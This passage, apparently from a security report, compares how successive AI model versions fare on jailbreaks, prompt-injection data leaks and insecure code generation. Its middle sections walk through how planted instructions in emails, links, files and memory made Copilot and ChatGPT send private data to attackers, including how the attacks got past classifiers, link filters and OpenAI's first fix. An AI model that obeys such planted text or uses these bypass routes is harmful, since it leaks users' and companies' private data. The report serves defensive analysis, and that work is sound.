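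Liu and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they measured how often each version refused forbidden requests. In GPT-3.5, version 1106 resisted jailbreaks best and its successor, 0125, did worse. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused only 53.7% of forbidden questions even when the researchers asked them plainly. That version was the default at the time, so customers who hadn't chosen a version got it. GPT-4o improved across its versions, and its November 2024 snapshot was generally the most resistant.

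Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, examined a different kind of misuse. They asked each model to do nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, with each of 1,357 pieces of harmful text, which produced 12,213 responses per model. They then used OpenAI's moderation tool to classify each response as harmful or not. The tool's classifications matched human labels for about 81% of a sample.

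| Version, oldest first within each model | Average rate of harmful responses | Average number of the nine tasks with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 44.8% | 4.035 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 40.2% | 3.577 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | 43.5% | 3.981 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 20.1% | 1.698 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 21.7% | 1.905 |

The GPT-3.5 results look like a true regression. Misuse risk fell with one update, and the next reversed most of the improvement on the same tests. Liu and colleagues saw jailbreak resistance rise and fall across the same three versions, which makes a fluke less likely, although the two teams share several members. The increase in misuse risk in GPT-4 Turbo is much smaller, and customers would be unlikely to notice it.

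Chu and colleagues also found that the safer GPT-3.5 versions were less capable. Of the three versions, those that ranked higher on a public leaderboard of model quality were also riskier. With only three versions this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that some apparent safety is an inability to do the task.

### What newer tests show

Huang and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They combined 60 malicious questions with 11 published jailbreak methods and tried the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. They counted an attack as successful only if the response reflected the meaning of the malicious question and answered it completely. Success rates were generally lower for newer models, especially within the same family.

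Shang, Wei and Bai (2025) asked in *Evolving Security in LLMs* whether newer model versions are more secure. They used four attack techniques and three defences on models including LLaMA, Mistral and GPT-4, and treated model size as a separate question. Separating the two is useful because new models are often bigger or smaller than the ones they replace, and Huang and colleagues found that size also affects the results. The study's abstract doesn't give the answer on newer versions.

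Other recent studies found that newer models can be less safe. *PandaGuard* (2025) plotted attack success against release date for a range of models and found no consistent improvement. Safety varied more among the newer models, and Alibaba's Qwen3 could be less safe than its Qwen2.5. In the study by Chu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

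The GPT-5.2 result is partly a matter of policy. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should refuse to translate extremist text, as a conscientious human translator would. But a company's security team may need to translate a threatening email, and would have little use for a model that refuses. A higher rate on this test therefore shows that a model is more willing to process harmful text, which some customers will want but which could still be a problem for a public translation service.

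The newest comparison, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests. It used two kinds of automated attack on each model, one that makes a single attempt and one that adapts to the model's replies. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judging models, each from a different vendor, rated the response harmful.

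| Model | Success, both kinds | Single attempt | Adaptive | Share of attacks that got any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 3.00% | 8.52% | 91.0% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.42% | 5.02% | 56.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 7.63% | 8.75% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three models, and Fable 5.1 the least. The biggest change was in the success rate of single-attempt attacks, which rose about eighteenfold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying to nearly half the attacks. Among attacks that got a reply, adaptive ones succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%), but single-attempt ones still succeeded far less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.5%).

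The comparison between the two Fable models has a serious weakness, because Franco used a newer and possibly stronger attacking model against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates evenly, whereas adaptive attacks on child safety succeeded only about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a new attacker could be better at some kinds of request than others. Franco defends only the direction of the change, not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he hasn't done so.

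Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 did better than Fable 5.1 when at least three had to agree, but slightly worse when one or two were enough.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. Huang and colleagues looked at a trend across many releases, while Chu and colleagues and Franco compared particular models. A trend can improve over several years even if one update makes things worse. A deployer goes through the updates one at a time, so a good trend doesn't protect it if its own upgrade is one of the bad ones.

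A study that uses well-known attacks, as Huang and colleagues' did, will also tend to find progress because providers have had time to train newer models against them. Franco reports a separate test in which fixed attacks, which didn't adapt to the model, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against the same models.

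Researchers also use different methods to score responses. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing methods on 330 human-labelled responses, excluding obvious refusals. Two methods detected none of the successful jailbreaks. The method from *JailbreakRadar* detected nearly all of them, but about three-quarters of the responses it flagged were false alarms. A model that starts giving cooperative-sounding but useless answers would look more dangerous under that method and safer under JailMeter's.

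For a company with an agent, the most important distinction is between jailbreak resistance and injection resistance. As Zang points out, a model can refuse to write malware and still carry out a malicious tool call hidden in a retrieved document. None of these version comparisons measured whether a model obeys planted text while doing its user's work, which is how the Promptfoo customer's agent failed. The customer could not have predicted that failure from a better jailbreak score for GPT-4.1.

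## Data leaks that returned in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT

Promptfoo's customer could repair its own agent by rewriting the prompt and restricting the tools. A company that buys a finished assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT, has to wait for the vendor to make such repairs. Between January 2025 and August 2026, security researchers repeatedly showed that outsiders could make these assistants send them private data. More than once, researchers found a new way to do this after the vendor had blocked an earlier one.

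None of these leaks is a proven regression. The clearest case is in ChatGPT, where the security company Radware got around an incomplete fix less than two months after OpenAI introduced it. The Copilot leaks are harder to classify, but most look like separate flaws of the same class with some parts in common.

### What has to fail for data to leak

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, names three conditions that together make a system leak data: it can access private data, it reads text that an attacker can write, and it can send data out. He had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products.

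An assistant that summarises email meets the first two conditions. The third is easier to overlook, because even an assistant that can't send email may be able to open a web page or display a picture stored on another site. To do either, the assistant or the user's browser has to request a web address, which can contain data. Whoever runs the site can read that data in the site's log.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the leak. Vendors have concentrated on removing the third, probably because an assistant that can't read mail or company files isn't much use in an office.

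### Copilot from EchoLeak to CoSnitch

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the first of the Copilot leaks. Ravia (2025), who worked on it, describes it in the article that Willison was commenting on. Another security company, Varonis, found three more and describes two of them in *SearchLeak* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026). The CVE numbers below identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.

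| Date | Event | Product |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports EchoLeak to Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| April to May 2025 | Microsoft begins repairs, then completes them on its servers | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes CVE-2025-32711 and Aim Labs its research | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| December 2025 | Varonis reports CoSnitch to Microsoft | Copilot Personal |
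| By 14 January 2026 | Microsoft fixes Reprompt, another Varonis find | Copilot Personal |
| March 2026 | CVE-2026-24299 becomes public | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft assigns CVE-2026-42824 to SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise |
| 15 June 2026 | Varonis publishes SearchLeak, which Microsoft has fixed | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise |
| 18 August 2026 | Microsoft completes the CoSnitch fix and publishes CVE-2026-24301 | Copilot Personal |

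In EchoLeak, the attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's files. Instructions in the email made Copilot put the most sensitive information it could find into an image address, which the browser then requested automatically. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual.

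The attack got past three protections. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but Aim Labs had phrased them as if they were meant for the human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only one of several ways to write them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on.

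*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that Microsoft deployed the fix on its servers in May 2025. Accounts that date it to June give the month of publication. The paper adds that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to exclude outside communications from the material Copilot uses in some contexts, and that Copilot began to strip the relevant links and images from incoming external content.

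Both changes deal with content that arrives from outside, such as an email. A year later, in SearchLeak, Varonis instead put its instructions in a link to Microsoft's own Copilot search page. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the instructions as her request and searched her mailbox, calendar and files.

SearchLeak also exploited a mistake in timing. Microsoft's filter made images in Copilot's answer harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser started loading them while Copilot was still writing. The browser's request went to Bing, an approved site, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's site to fetch the supposed image.

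Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever Microsoft did about the Teams service, Bing could still be used in much the same way. The list was supposed to limit where data could go, but it couldn't do that while any site on it would forward a request to an address the attacker chose.

Varonis had first used this entry point in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes how a click on a link exposed the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued even after the user closed the chat. Varonis expected stronger protection in the enterprise product and was surprised that the same technique worked there. Varonis doesn't give the date of that test, so it's unclear whether Microsoft had already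 fixed Reprompt by then.

Much less is public about the flaw from March 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) describes it as a command injection that could disclose information and required some action by the user. That isn't enough to connect it with EchoLeak, because Microsoft used similar words for EchoLeak and CoSnitch even though the two worked quite differently.

CoSnitch is the password leak that the press reported in August 2026. When a user clicked a link, Copilot ran the attacker's request without confirmation. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. Varonis showed how Copilot's ability to open web pages could deliver such data to an attacker. A second weakness let a web page add instructions to Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page, and these instructions affected later conversations.

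SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) calls this an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis names Copilot Personal, and Microsoft lists the affected product as "Copilot Web". ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft said enterprise customers are unaffected. A company's data could still have been at risk if an employee had connected a work account to the consumer assistant, and the company's own Copilot settings might not prevent that connection.

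### ChatGPT from ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

The ChatGPT sequence is shorter, and it is better documented because Radware found both flaws and published a timeline for each. The dates below come mainly from Radware's *ShadowLeak* and *ZombieAgent*. Radware gives no CVE number for either flaw.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes researchers' findings to vendors |
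| Early August 2025 | OpenAI fixes the flaw without telling Radware |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges the flaw and marks it as resolved |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware makes ShadowLeak public |
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent |
| 30 September 2025 | Bugcrowd reproduces the attack and forwards it to OpenAI |
| 28 October 2025 | Bugcrowd contacts OpenAI again after Radware inquires |
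| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent, 81 days after the report |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes its research on ZombieAgent |

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources for up to half an hour before writing a report. Suppose a user connects her Gmail account and asks for a report on the day's messages, one of which contains hidden instructions from an attacker. In Radware's demonstration, such instructions made the agent take an employee's name and address from another email and send them to a site that Radware controlled.

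The agent refused Radware's first, direct requests, and later attempts worked only some of the time. Radware kept refining the email until the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though it doesn't say how many tests it ran. A company that had tried only the first version would have concluded that the agent was safe.

The Deep Research agent opened the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, whereas EchoLeak depended on the user's browser. A company's web filters and monitoring software inspect only traffic that passes through its network or devices, so they could not detect the agent's request. Radware also found that OpenAI restricted the sites from which ChatGPT could display images but had no comparable restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open.

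ShadowLeak depended on adding stolen data to a web address. OpenAI blocked it by stopping ChatGPT from changing addresses, even if told to. ChatGPT would still open an address exactly as it had received it.

OpenAI's rule restricted one way of putting data into a request, but an outsider could still decide which sites ChatGPT contacted. In the ZombieAgent attack, the attacker supplied a set of complete web addresses, so ChatGPT could follow the rule and still leak information through its choice of which to open. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press report from January 2026, says that Radware found the bypass with modest effort and that the bypass "effectively revived ShadowLeak".

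A second protection had a similar gap. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the service afterward. A malicious file that the user shared with ChatGPT could therefore store instructions in its memory that made it leak data in later chats. Radware also showed how an attack could spread. ChatGPT would disclose addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server would send the same email to each of them.

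OpenAI's second fix came closer to addressing the underlying problem. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI barred the agent from opening links that came from emails, except some that were already publicly known. This limits an attacker's ability to choose where the data goes, however it is encoded. But ChatGPT still has to read strangers' emails alongside private ones, and a rule about links in emails doesn't by itself cover links in shared files, where Radware had also planted instructions.

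The exposure probably lasted longer than OpenAI's fix dates suggest. The second fix came on 16 December, 181 days after the first report on 18 June. For about 130 of those days, OpenAI hadn't yet fixed a working attack that Radware had reported. In the remaining weeks, from early August to 26 September, ZombieAgent would probably have worked, because the only known obstacle was the rule it was designed to get around.

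### Which of the leaks were regressions

| Later flaw | Earlier flaw | Classification | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieAgent | ShadowLeak | Incomplete fix | OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing addresses, and the variant used unchanged ones |
| SearchLeak | EchoLeak | Separate flaw of the same class | It had a new entrance and exploited a timing error, but again used an approved Microsoft service to get data out |
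| SearchLeak | Reprompt | Same weakness in a related product | Both attacks put instructions in a link, one for the enterprise version and one for the consumer version |
| CoSnitch | Reprompt | Probably an incomplete fix | Copilot Personal still accepted instructions from a link after Microsoft fixed Reprompt |
| CVE-2026-24299 | EchoLeak | Unclear | The published description is too general |

It would be unfair to call the whole SearchLeak chain a failed repair, because Microsoft could have repaired everything specific to EchoLeak and still have had the timing error. That reasoning does not apply to the route the data took out. EchoLeak had shown that an approved site can forward data to an unapproved one, and Microsoft might have found Bing by reviewing every other approved site for the same behaviour.

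Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, so Microsoft already knew about it when the press reported the Reprompt fix in mid-January. Microsoft did not finish fixing CoSnitch until August. Fame Systems (2026) mentions a quiet partial fix in February, but neither Varonis nor Microsoft's security record confirms it. If that fix happened and stopped some version of the attack, CoSnitch would itself have had an incomplete fix.

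CoSnitch is also the only case with any hint of a true regression. Varonis found the flaw by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a request automatically. Copilot answered that Microsoft had disabled the settings that once allowed this, and named them. Varonis tried one, and it worked. If Microsoft had really disabled that setting, it was later turned back on.

But the only evidence for this history is a chatbot's explanation of its own software. A language model can easily produce a plausible account of a protection that never existed, or that covered only some uses of the setting. Proving a regression would require showing a version of Copilot in which the setting didn't work. Microsoft could check this in its own records, but customers can't.

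The weaknesses that vendors repaired or missed in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT were mostly in ordinary software around the model, such as link filters and lists of approved sites. Keeping the same model version wouldn't have closed these gaps. None of these published accounts attributes a leak's return to a new model, whereas in Promptfoo's case, and when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7, resistance to planted instructions fell from one model to the next.

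The repairs left a weakness in the model, which followed an outsider's instructions in every attack whose workings are public. Ravia argues that such instructions are hard to detect because an email telling an assistant what to do can look just like one written for a colleague. As long as this remains true, a vendor that blocks one route for leaking data has to expect researchers, and perhaps criminals, to look for another.

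### How a flaw in one assistant reaches many companies

Microsoft and OpenAI each run their assistant as a shared service. Each customer has its own tenant, which keeps its users and files separate from other customers', but all tenants share the same link filter or search page. So a method that gets past the filter in a researcher's test tenant will probably work in the others.

Over 10,000 businesses used Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. Radware (2025) cited ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users when it announced ShadowLeak. These figures count the customers who could have been exposed, but an attacker could have stolen data from only some of them. ShadowLeak worked only if a user had connected a source of private data and asked Deep Research to read it. SearchLeak required the attacker to get someone to click a link.

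Copilot works with the permissions of the employee using it, so the data an attacker can take through SearchLeak depends on who clicks the link. A warehouse worker's click might expose shift plans and a few personal emails, while the finance director's could expose salaries, acquisition plans and unpublished earnings. Varonis also warns that attackers could use login codes and password-reset links found in email to get into other systems.

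Permission checks don't stop the attack, because the finance director is allowed to read the salary file and Copilot opens it on her behalf. Separating one company's tenant from another's doesn't stop it either, because the data leaves through the assistant without having to enter another customer's tenant. A company with careless internal permissions will lose more, because Copilot can search every old folder that an employee can open but has forgotten.

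Ordinary security tools may detect little of these attacks. SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine Microsoft domain, so a filter that looks for suspicious sites might not block it. In CoSnitch, Copilot's requests to outside pages looked the same as those it makes when it summarises a web page. In ShadowLeak, the data leaked without passing through the customer's network.

Customers also have little control over when a flaw appears or is removed. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. A company can reduce the risk by not connecting its mailbox to ChatGPT, but then it loses the feature. Once it connects the mailbox, the vendor decides when it receives changes.

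Vendors can take months to fix a leak. Microsoft took between three and five months to fix EchoLeak, and about eight months to fix CoSnitch. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. SC Media reports that a data-theft attack on Elon Musk's Grok still worked in August 2026, although Grok's developer had learned of it in June.

Customers also can't easily check a repair made on someone else's servers. If a company had tried Radware's published ShadowLeak email on its own ChatGPT account in late September 2025, the attack would presumably have failed, and the company might have concluded that OpenAI had closed the leak. That conclusion would have been wrong, because Radware already had a variant that worked.

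Instructions stored in an assistant's memory make a repair harder to judge, because a fix that prevents new entries doesn't necessarily remove old ones. Varonis found that instructions planted in Copilot's memory survived password changes and remained until the user deleted them. After any flaw that lets an outsider write to an assistant's memory, a company would want to know whether the vendor has also removed any instructions attackers may have planted.

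However, a major advantage of fixing a flaw on the vendor's servers is that every customer gets the fix at once. When companies install software themselves, some apply a patch the same day and others leave it for months, and attackers can study the patch to learn how to attack the slower ones. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak for every customer when Aim Labs published it in June 2025, so a small firm without a security team was as well protected against it as a large bank.

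That advantage probably outweighs the loss of control for most small companies, which would rarely test a patch before installing it. This is less clear for a large company with its own security staff, which might have disconnected its most sensitive mailboxes for the 81 days that ZombieAgent remained open if it had known about the flaw. But a warning to every large customer would also have reached some attackers, and OpenAI had no fix to offer. Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping quiet during a repair, though it weakens the longer the repair takes.

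### Demonstrations and known theft

None of the researchers who reported these attacks found a criminal using one. They demonstrated the attacks on accounts and data they controlled. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in general use, not that it had real victims.

| Flaw | Published evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected |
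| CVE-2026-24299 | Listed as not exploited |
| SearchLeak | Thailand's national computer emergency team knew of no active exploitation |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft and Varonis both report none |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent | Radware describes only demonstrations |

The information on SearchLeak comes from ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). ThaiCERT published it two days after Varonis's report, so there had been little time for evidence to emerge.

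One entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), does say that data thefts occurred before OpenAI's December fix. The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated, and Radware's own account describes no thefts. The software that wrote the summary most likely misreported Radware's demonstrations as attacks. A company that uses the database to count losses would then include one that may never have happened.

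The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because ShadowLeak left customers no trace to report. OpenAI and Microsoft are better placed to look for attacks because they run the servers, so Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak deserves more weight than a customer's failure to notice anything. However, Ravia reports that assurance without explaining how Microsoft checked.

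There is also some reason to think others could have found the same flaws. For CoSnitch, Microsoft credits three people: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no listed employer. The record doesn't show whether they worked separately. If they did, at least three people found the problem independently before it became public, and a criminal might have found it too.

A company can't judge how worried to be from published severity ratings alone. Microsoft rated all four Copilot flaws with CVE numbers in the timeline as critical, but their scores on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale, vary widely. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, while STAR Labs lists 5.3 for CVE-2026-24299. For SearchLeak, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers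 Steal Emails* (2026) lists two scores, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

CoSnitch has a CVSS score of 8.8, higher than SearchLeak's, even though SearchLeak affected the product that searches company files. The published base score reflects how difficult an attack is and what kinds of harm it can do, but not how much a particular customer has stored in the system. A company that used only the enterprise version had more reason to worry about SearchLeak.

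Aim Security, Radware and Varonis all sell protection against attacks like the ones they found, so they benefit when the danger sounds large. Microsoft and OpenAI repaired the flaws, so there is little doubt that they existed. The repairs don't show how often anyone used the flaws against a real company, and the best place to check is Microsoft's and OpenAI's server logs.

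## Security flaws in code written by successive models

When OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak on its servers, every ChatGPT customer got the fix at once. A provider can't do the same for code its models have already generated. A programmer asks a model for a function, checks that it works and saves it in the company's source code. If the function has a security flaw, correcting or retiring the model doesn't remove it. The flaw stays until someone at the company changes the function, and an attacker can exploit it without access to the model.

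A worse model can't damage code that an earlier one has already written. But each upgrade changes which flaws enter the repository from then on, and the older flaws remain. A company that has used four versions of a model may have the typical mistakes of all four in its code.

### How to measure working code and secure code

Two studies from 2026 compare the code that successive models write. Both use the same set of tasks from *CWEval* (2025). In each task, the model receives the start of a source file and writes the rest. The start gives a function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries the model may use. Each task involves a security-sensitive operation, such as unpacking an archive, but the comment never mentions security.

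One set of tests checks whether the function works correctly, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger one weakness. The 119 tasks cover five programming languages and 31 weakness types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type a number. Code fails the security test only if the input triggers the weakness, so there are few false alarms. But code that passes may still have a weakness that its test didn't cover.

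The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure. If a model writes 100 programs, and 80 work and 60 of those are also secure, the gap is 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points and the conditional vulnerability rate is 20/80, or 25%.

One measure can improve while the other stays the same. If the next version writes 95 working programs and 75 of them are secure, the gap is still 20 points, but the conditional vulnerability rate falls to 21%, so a developer who keeps only working code is a little safer.

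Both studies also calculate the gap for several attempts at a task. If p of the n programs written for a task work, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs works is 1 − C(n−p, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The average over all tasks is func@k. The same calculation for programs that also pass the security test gives func-sec@k, and the gap is func@k − func-sec@k. At fifty attempts, the gap is the expected share of tasks for which the model produces a working program but none that is also secure. The single-attempt figure is closer to normal use, since developers typically accept one answer.

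### GPT, Claude and Llama over four versions

The earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, covered 12 models, four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. It collected ten programs per task from each model, 14,280 in total. With ten attempts, GPT-5.2 produced working, secure code for 81.5% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 75%, and Llama 4 Scout for about 64%. The remaining gaps were 10, 17.7 and 25.2 points, respectively.

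The gap narrowed significantly for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. Over all four versions, the statistical model used by Cannavale and colleagues gives a narrowing of 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude, a substantial improvement. They call the improvement in GPT and Claude practically marginal, at about 5 points, but that figure covers only the first upgrade in each family.

Individual weaknesses fall into three patterns. Persistent blind spots are weaknesses whose rate stays near the maximum in every version. The main example is log injection, in which a program copies a user's message into a log without removing line breaks. An attacker can then add a forged entry, such as a successful login by an administrator. All 12 models had this flaw in 100% of their working programs for that type of task. HTTP response splitting, a similar failure to remove line breaks from a web server's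 headers, was almost as common.

In the second pattern, evolutionary divergence, some model families improve while others don't. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, fell from 99% to 44% of working programs in Claude but stayed near 100% in Llama. It also fell steeply in GPT, though the paper's figures for GPT-5.2 conflict, with 18% in the text and zero in the table of rates. The third pattern, regression anomalies, covers weaknesses that get worse in a later version.

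### Seven families over three versions

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*. They tested 32 models from OpenAI, Google and five makers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), covering three successive versions per family and smaller, cheaper models where these existed. Each model generated 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

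The table shows how much the gap changed, in percentage points, from each family's first version to its flagship. A minus sign means the gap narrowed.

| Family | Newest version, one attempt | Middle version, fifty attempts | Newest version, fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | −5.6 | not significant | −8.5 |
| Qwen | −5.0 | +7.4 | not significant |
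| Z.ai | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | −3.7 | +3.6 | not significant |
| Google | not significant | −11.4 | −10.7 |

Every family improved on at least one measure, but all still produced working programs that were vulnerable to the attack. On a single attempt, the share of such programs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share in a company's ordinary code is presumably lower, because all the tasks involve security-sensitive operations.

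A company that moved from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro got safer code on average. The published figures imply that the share of working programs with a flaw fell from about 44% to 30%. The gap between Google's shares of working and secure programs understates this improvement. It hardly changed, because the working share rose from 69% to 94% and the secure share rose by about as much.

A company that upgraded one version at a time could still get less secure code after an upgrade. For the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, the fifty-attempt gap widened at the middle version and then narrowed. Comparing only the oldest and newest models would not have shown the widening.

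Cheaper models need a separate check. The smaller model's gap didn't differ significantly from the flagship's in 13 of 22 comparisons, but it was wider in eight of the other nine. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was 6.3 points wider than Sol's for a single attempt, and Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst weakness types. Luna also had the highest injection rate of the GPT-5.6 models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a gap 4.8 points narrower than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

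Some of the improvement may not be real, because most of these models are newer than CWEval and their training data may include its tasks. Several families also moved from models that answer directly to models that reason first. That change can't be the whole explanation, because Cannavale and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.2 and the gap still narrowed.

Veracode, which sells code scanners, is more pessimistic. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers more than 150 models and finds that only 55% of tasks result in secure code. But an average over so many old and new models changes little when a few new ones improve. Veracode (2025) found a clear gain in OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, though little progress in most others. The other two 2026 studies are therefore better evidence on trends within a model family.

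### Weaknesses that appeared or came back

There were large changes in individual weaknesses that the averages do not show. The rates below, from Cannavale and colleagues, are the share of working programs that were insecure.

| Weakness | Versions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 | 0%, 90%, 100% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 100%, 100% |
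| Slow regular expressions (CWE-1333) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 | 0%, 64%, 75% |
| Unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 | 0%, 53% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| XPath injection (CWE-643) | Llama 3, 3.1, 3.3, 4 Scout | 0%, 93%, 100%, 0% |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | Llama 3.3, 4 Scout | 0%, 90% |

Out-of-bounds reads appeared in the model's code when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o. In this flaw, a program reads past the end of its own data and may reveal whatever is stored next to it. The same upgrade made the Promptfoo customer's agent easier to hijack, but it cut cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, from 92% to zero. The change helped companies that write web pages but may have hurt those that write C code for devices.

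These percentages can rest on very few programs. Some weakness types are tested with only one or two tasks, and a type with one task has ten programs per model in this study. For such a type, a jump from 0% to 100% means that the model changed how it solves one problem. Both studies found out-of-bounds reads in newer OpenAI models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they used the same tasks, so neither shows how common the flaw is elsewhere.

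Both teams use "regression" for any weakness that gets worse, but no weakness in the table disappeared and then returned. Among the versions tested, for example, the out-of-bounds read first appeared in GPT-4.1.

Santos de Moura and colleagues found a true regression in Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program runs a user's input as code, but the flaw returned with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models partly regressed on HTTP response splitting. GPT-5 avoided this flaw in more than half of its working programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of that gain.

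Other weaknesses had never gone away but got worse. Integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for its storage, was very rare in Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's code had it more often than code from any other family's latest model. Almost every working program from the newest DeepSeek models loaded untrusted data unsafely.

Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) increased in code written by the Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships, and this increase has the clearest explanation. Code from older models searched for the user's text literally, while code from the newest models treats it as a regular expression, a pattern language in which some patterns take extremely long to match. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can keep the server busy. The newer function is more flexible, so a developer comparing the two might well prefer it.

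### Whether asking for secure code helps

Neither study tests whether asking for secure code helps across successive versions. CWEval offers prompts with and without an instruction to write secure code, and both teams used the ones without it to see what developers get when they don't mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to test the prompts that include the instruction. *CWEval* reports a test of a simple reminder on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it covered only one version of each model, so it can't show whether a reminder stops a flaw from returning at the next upgrade.

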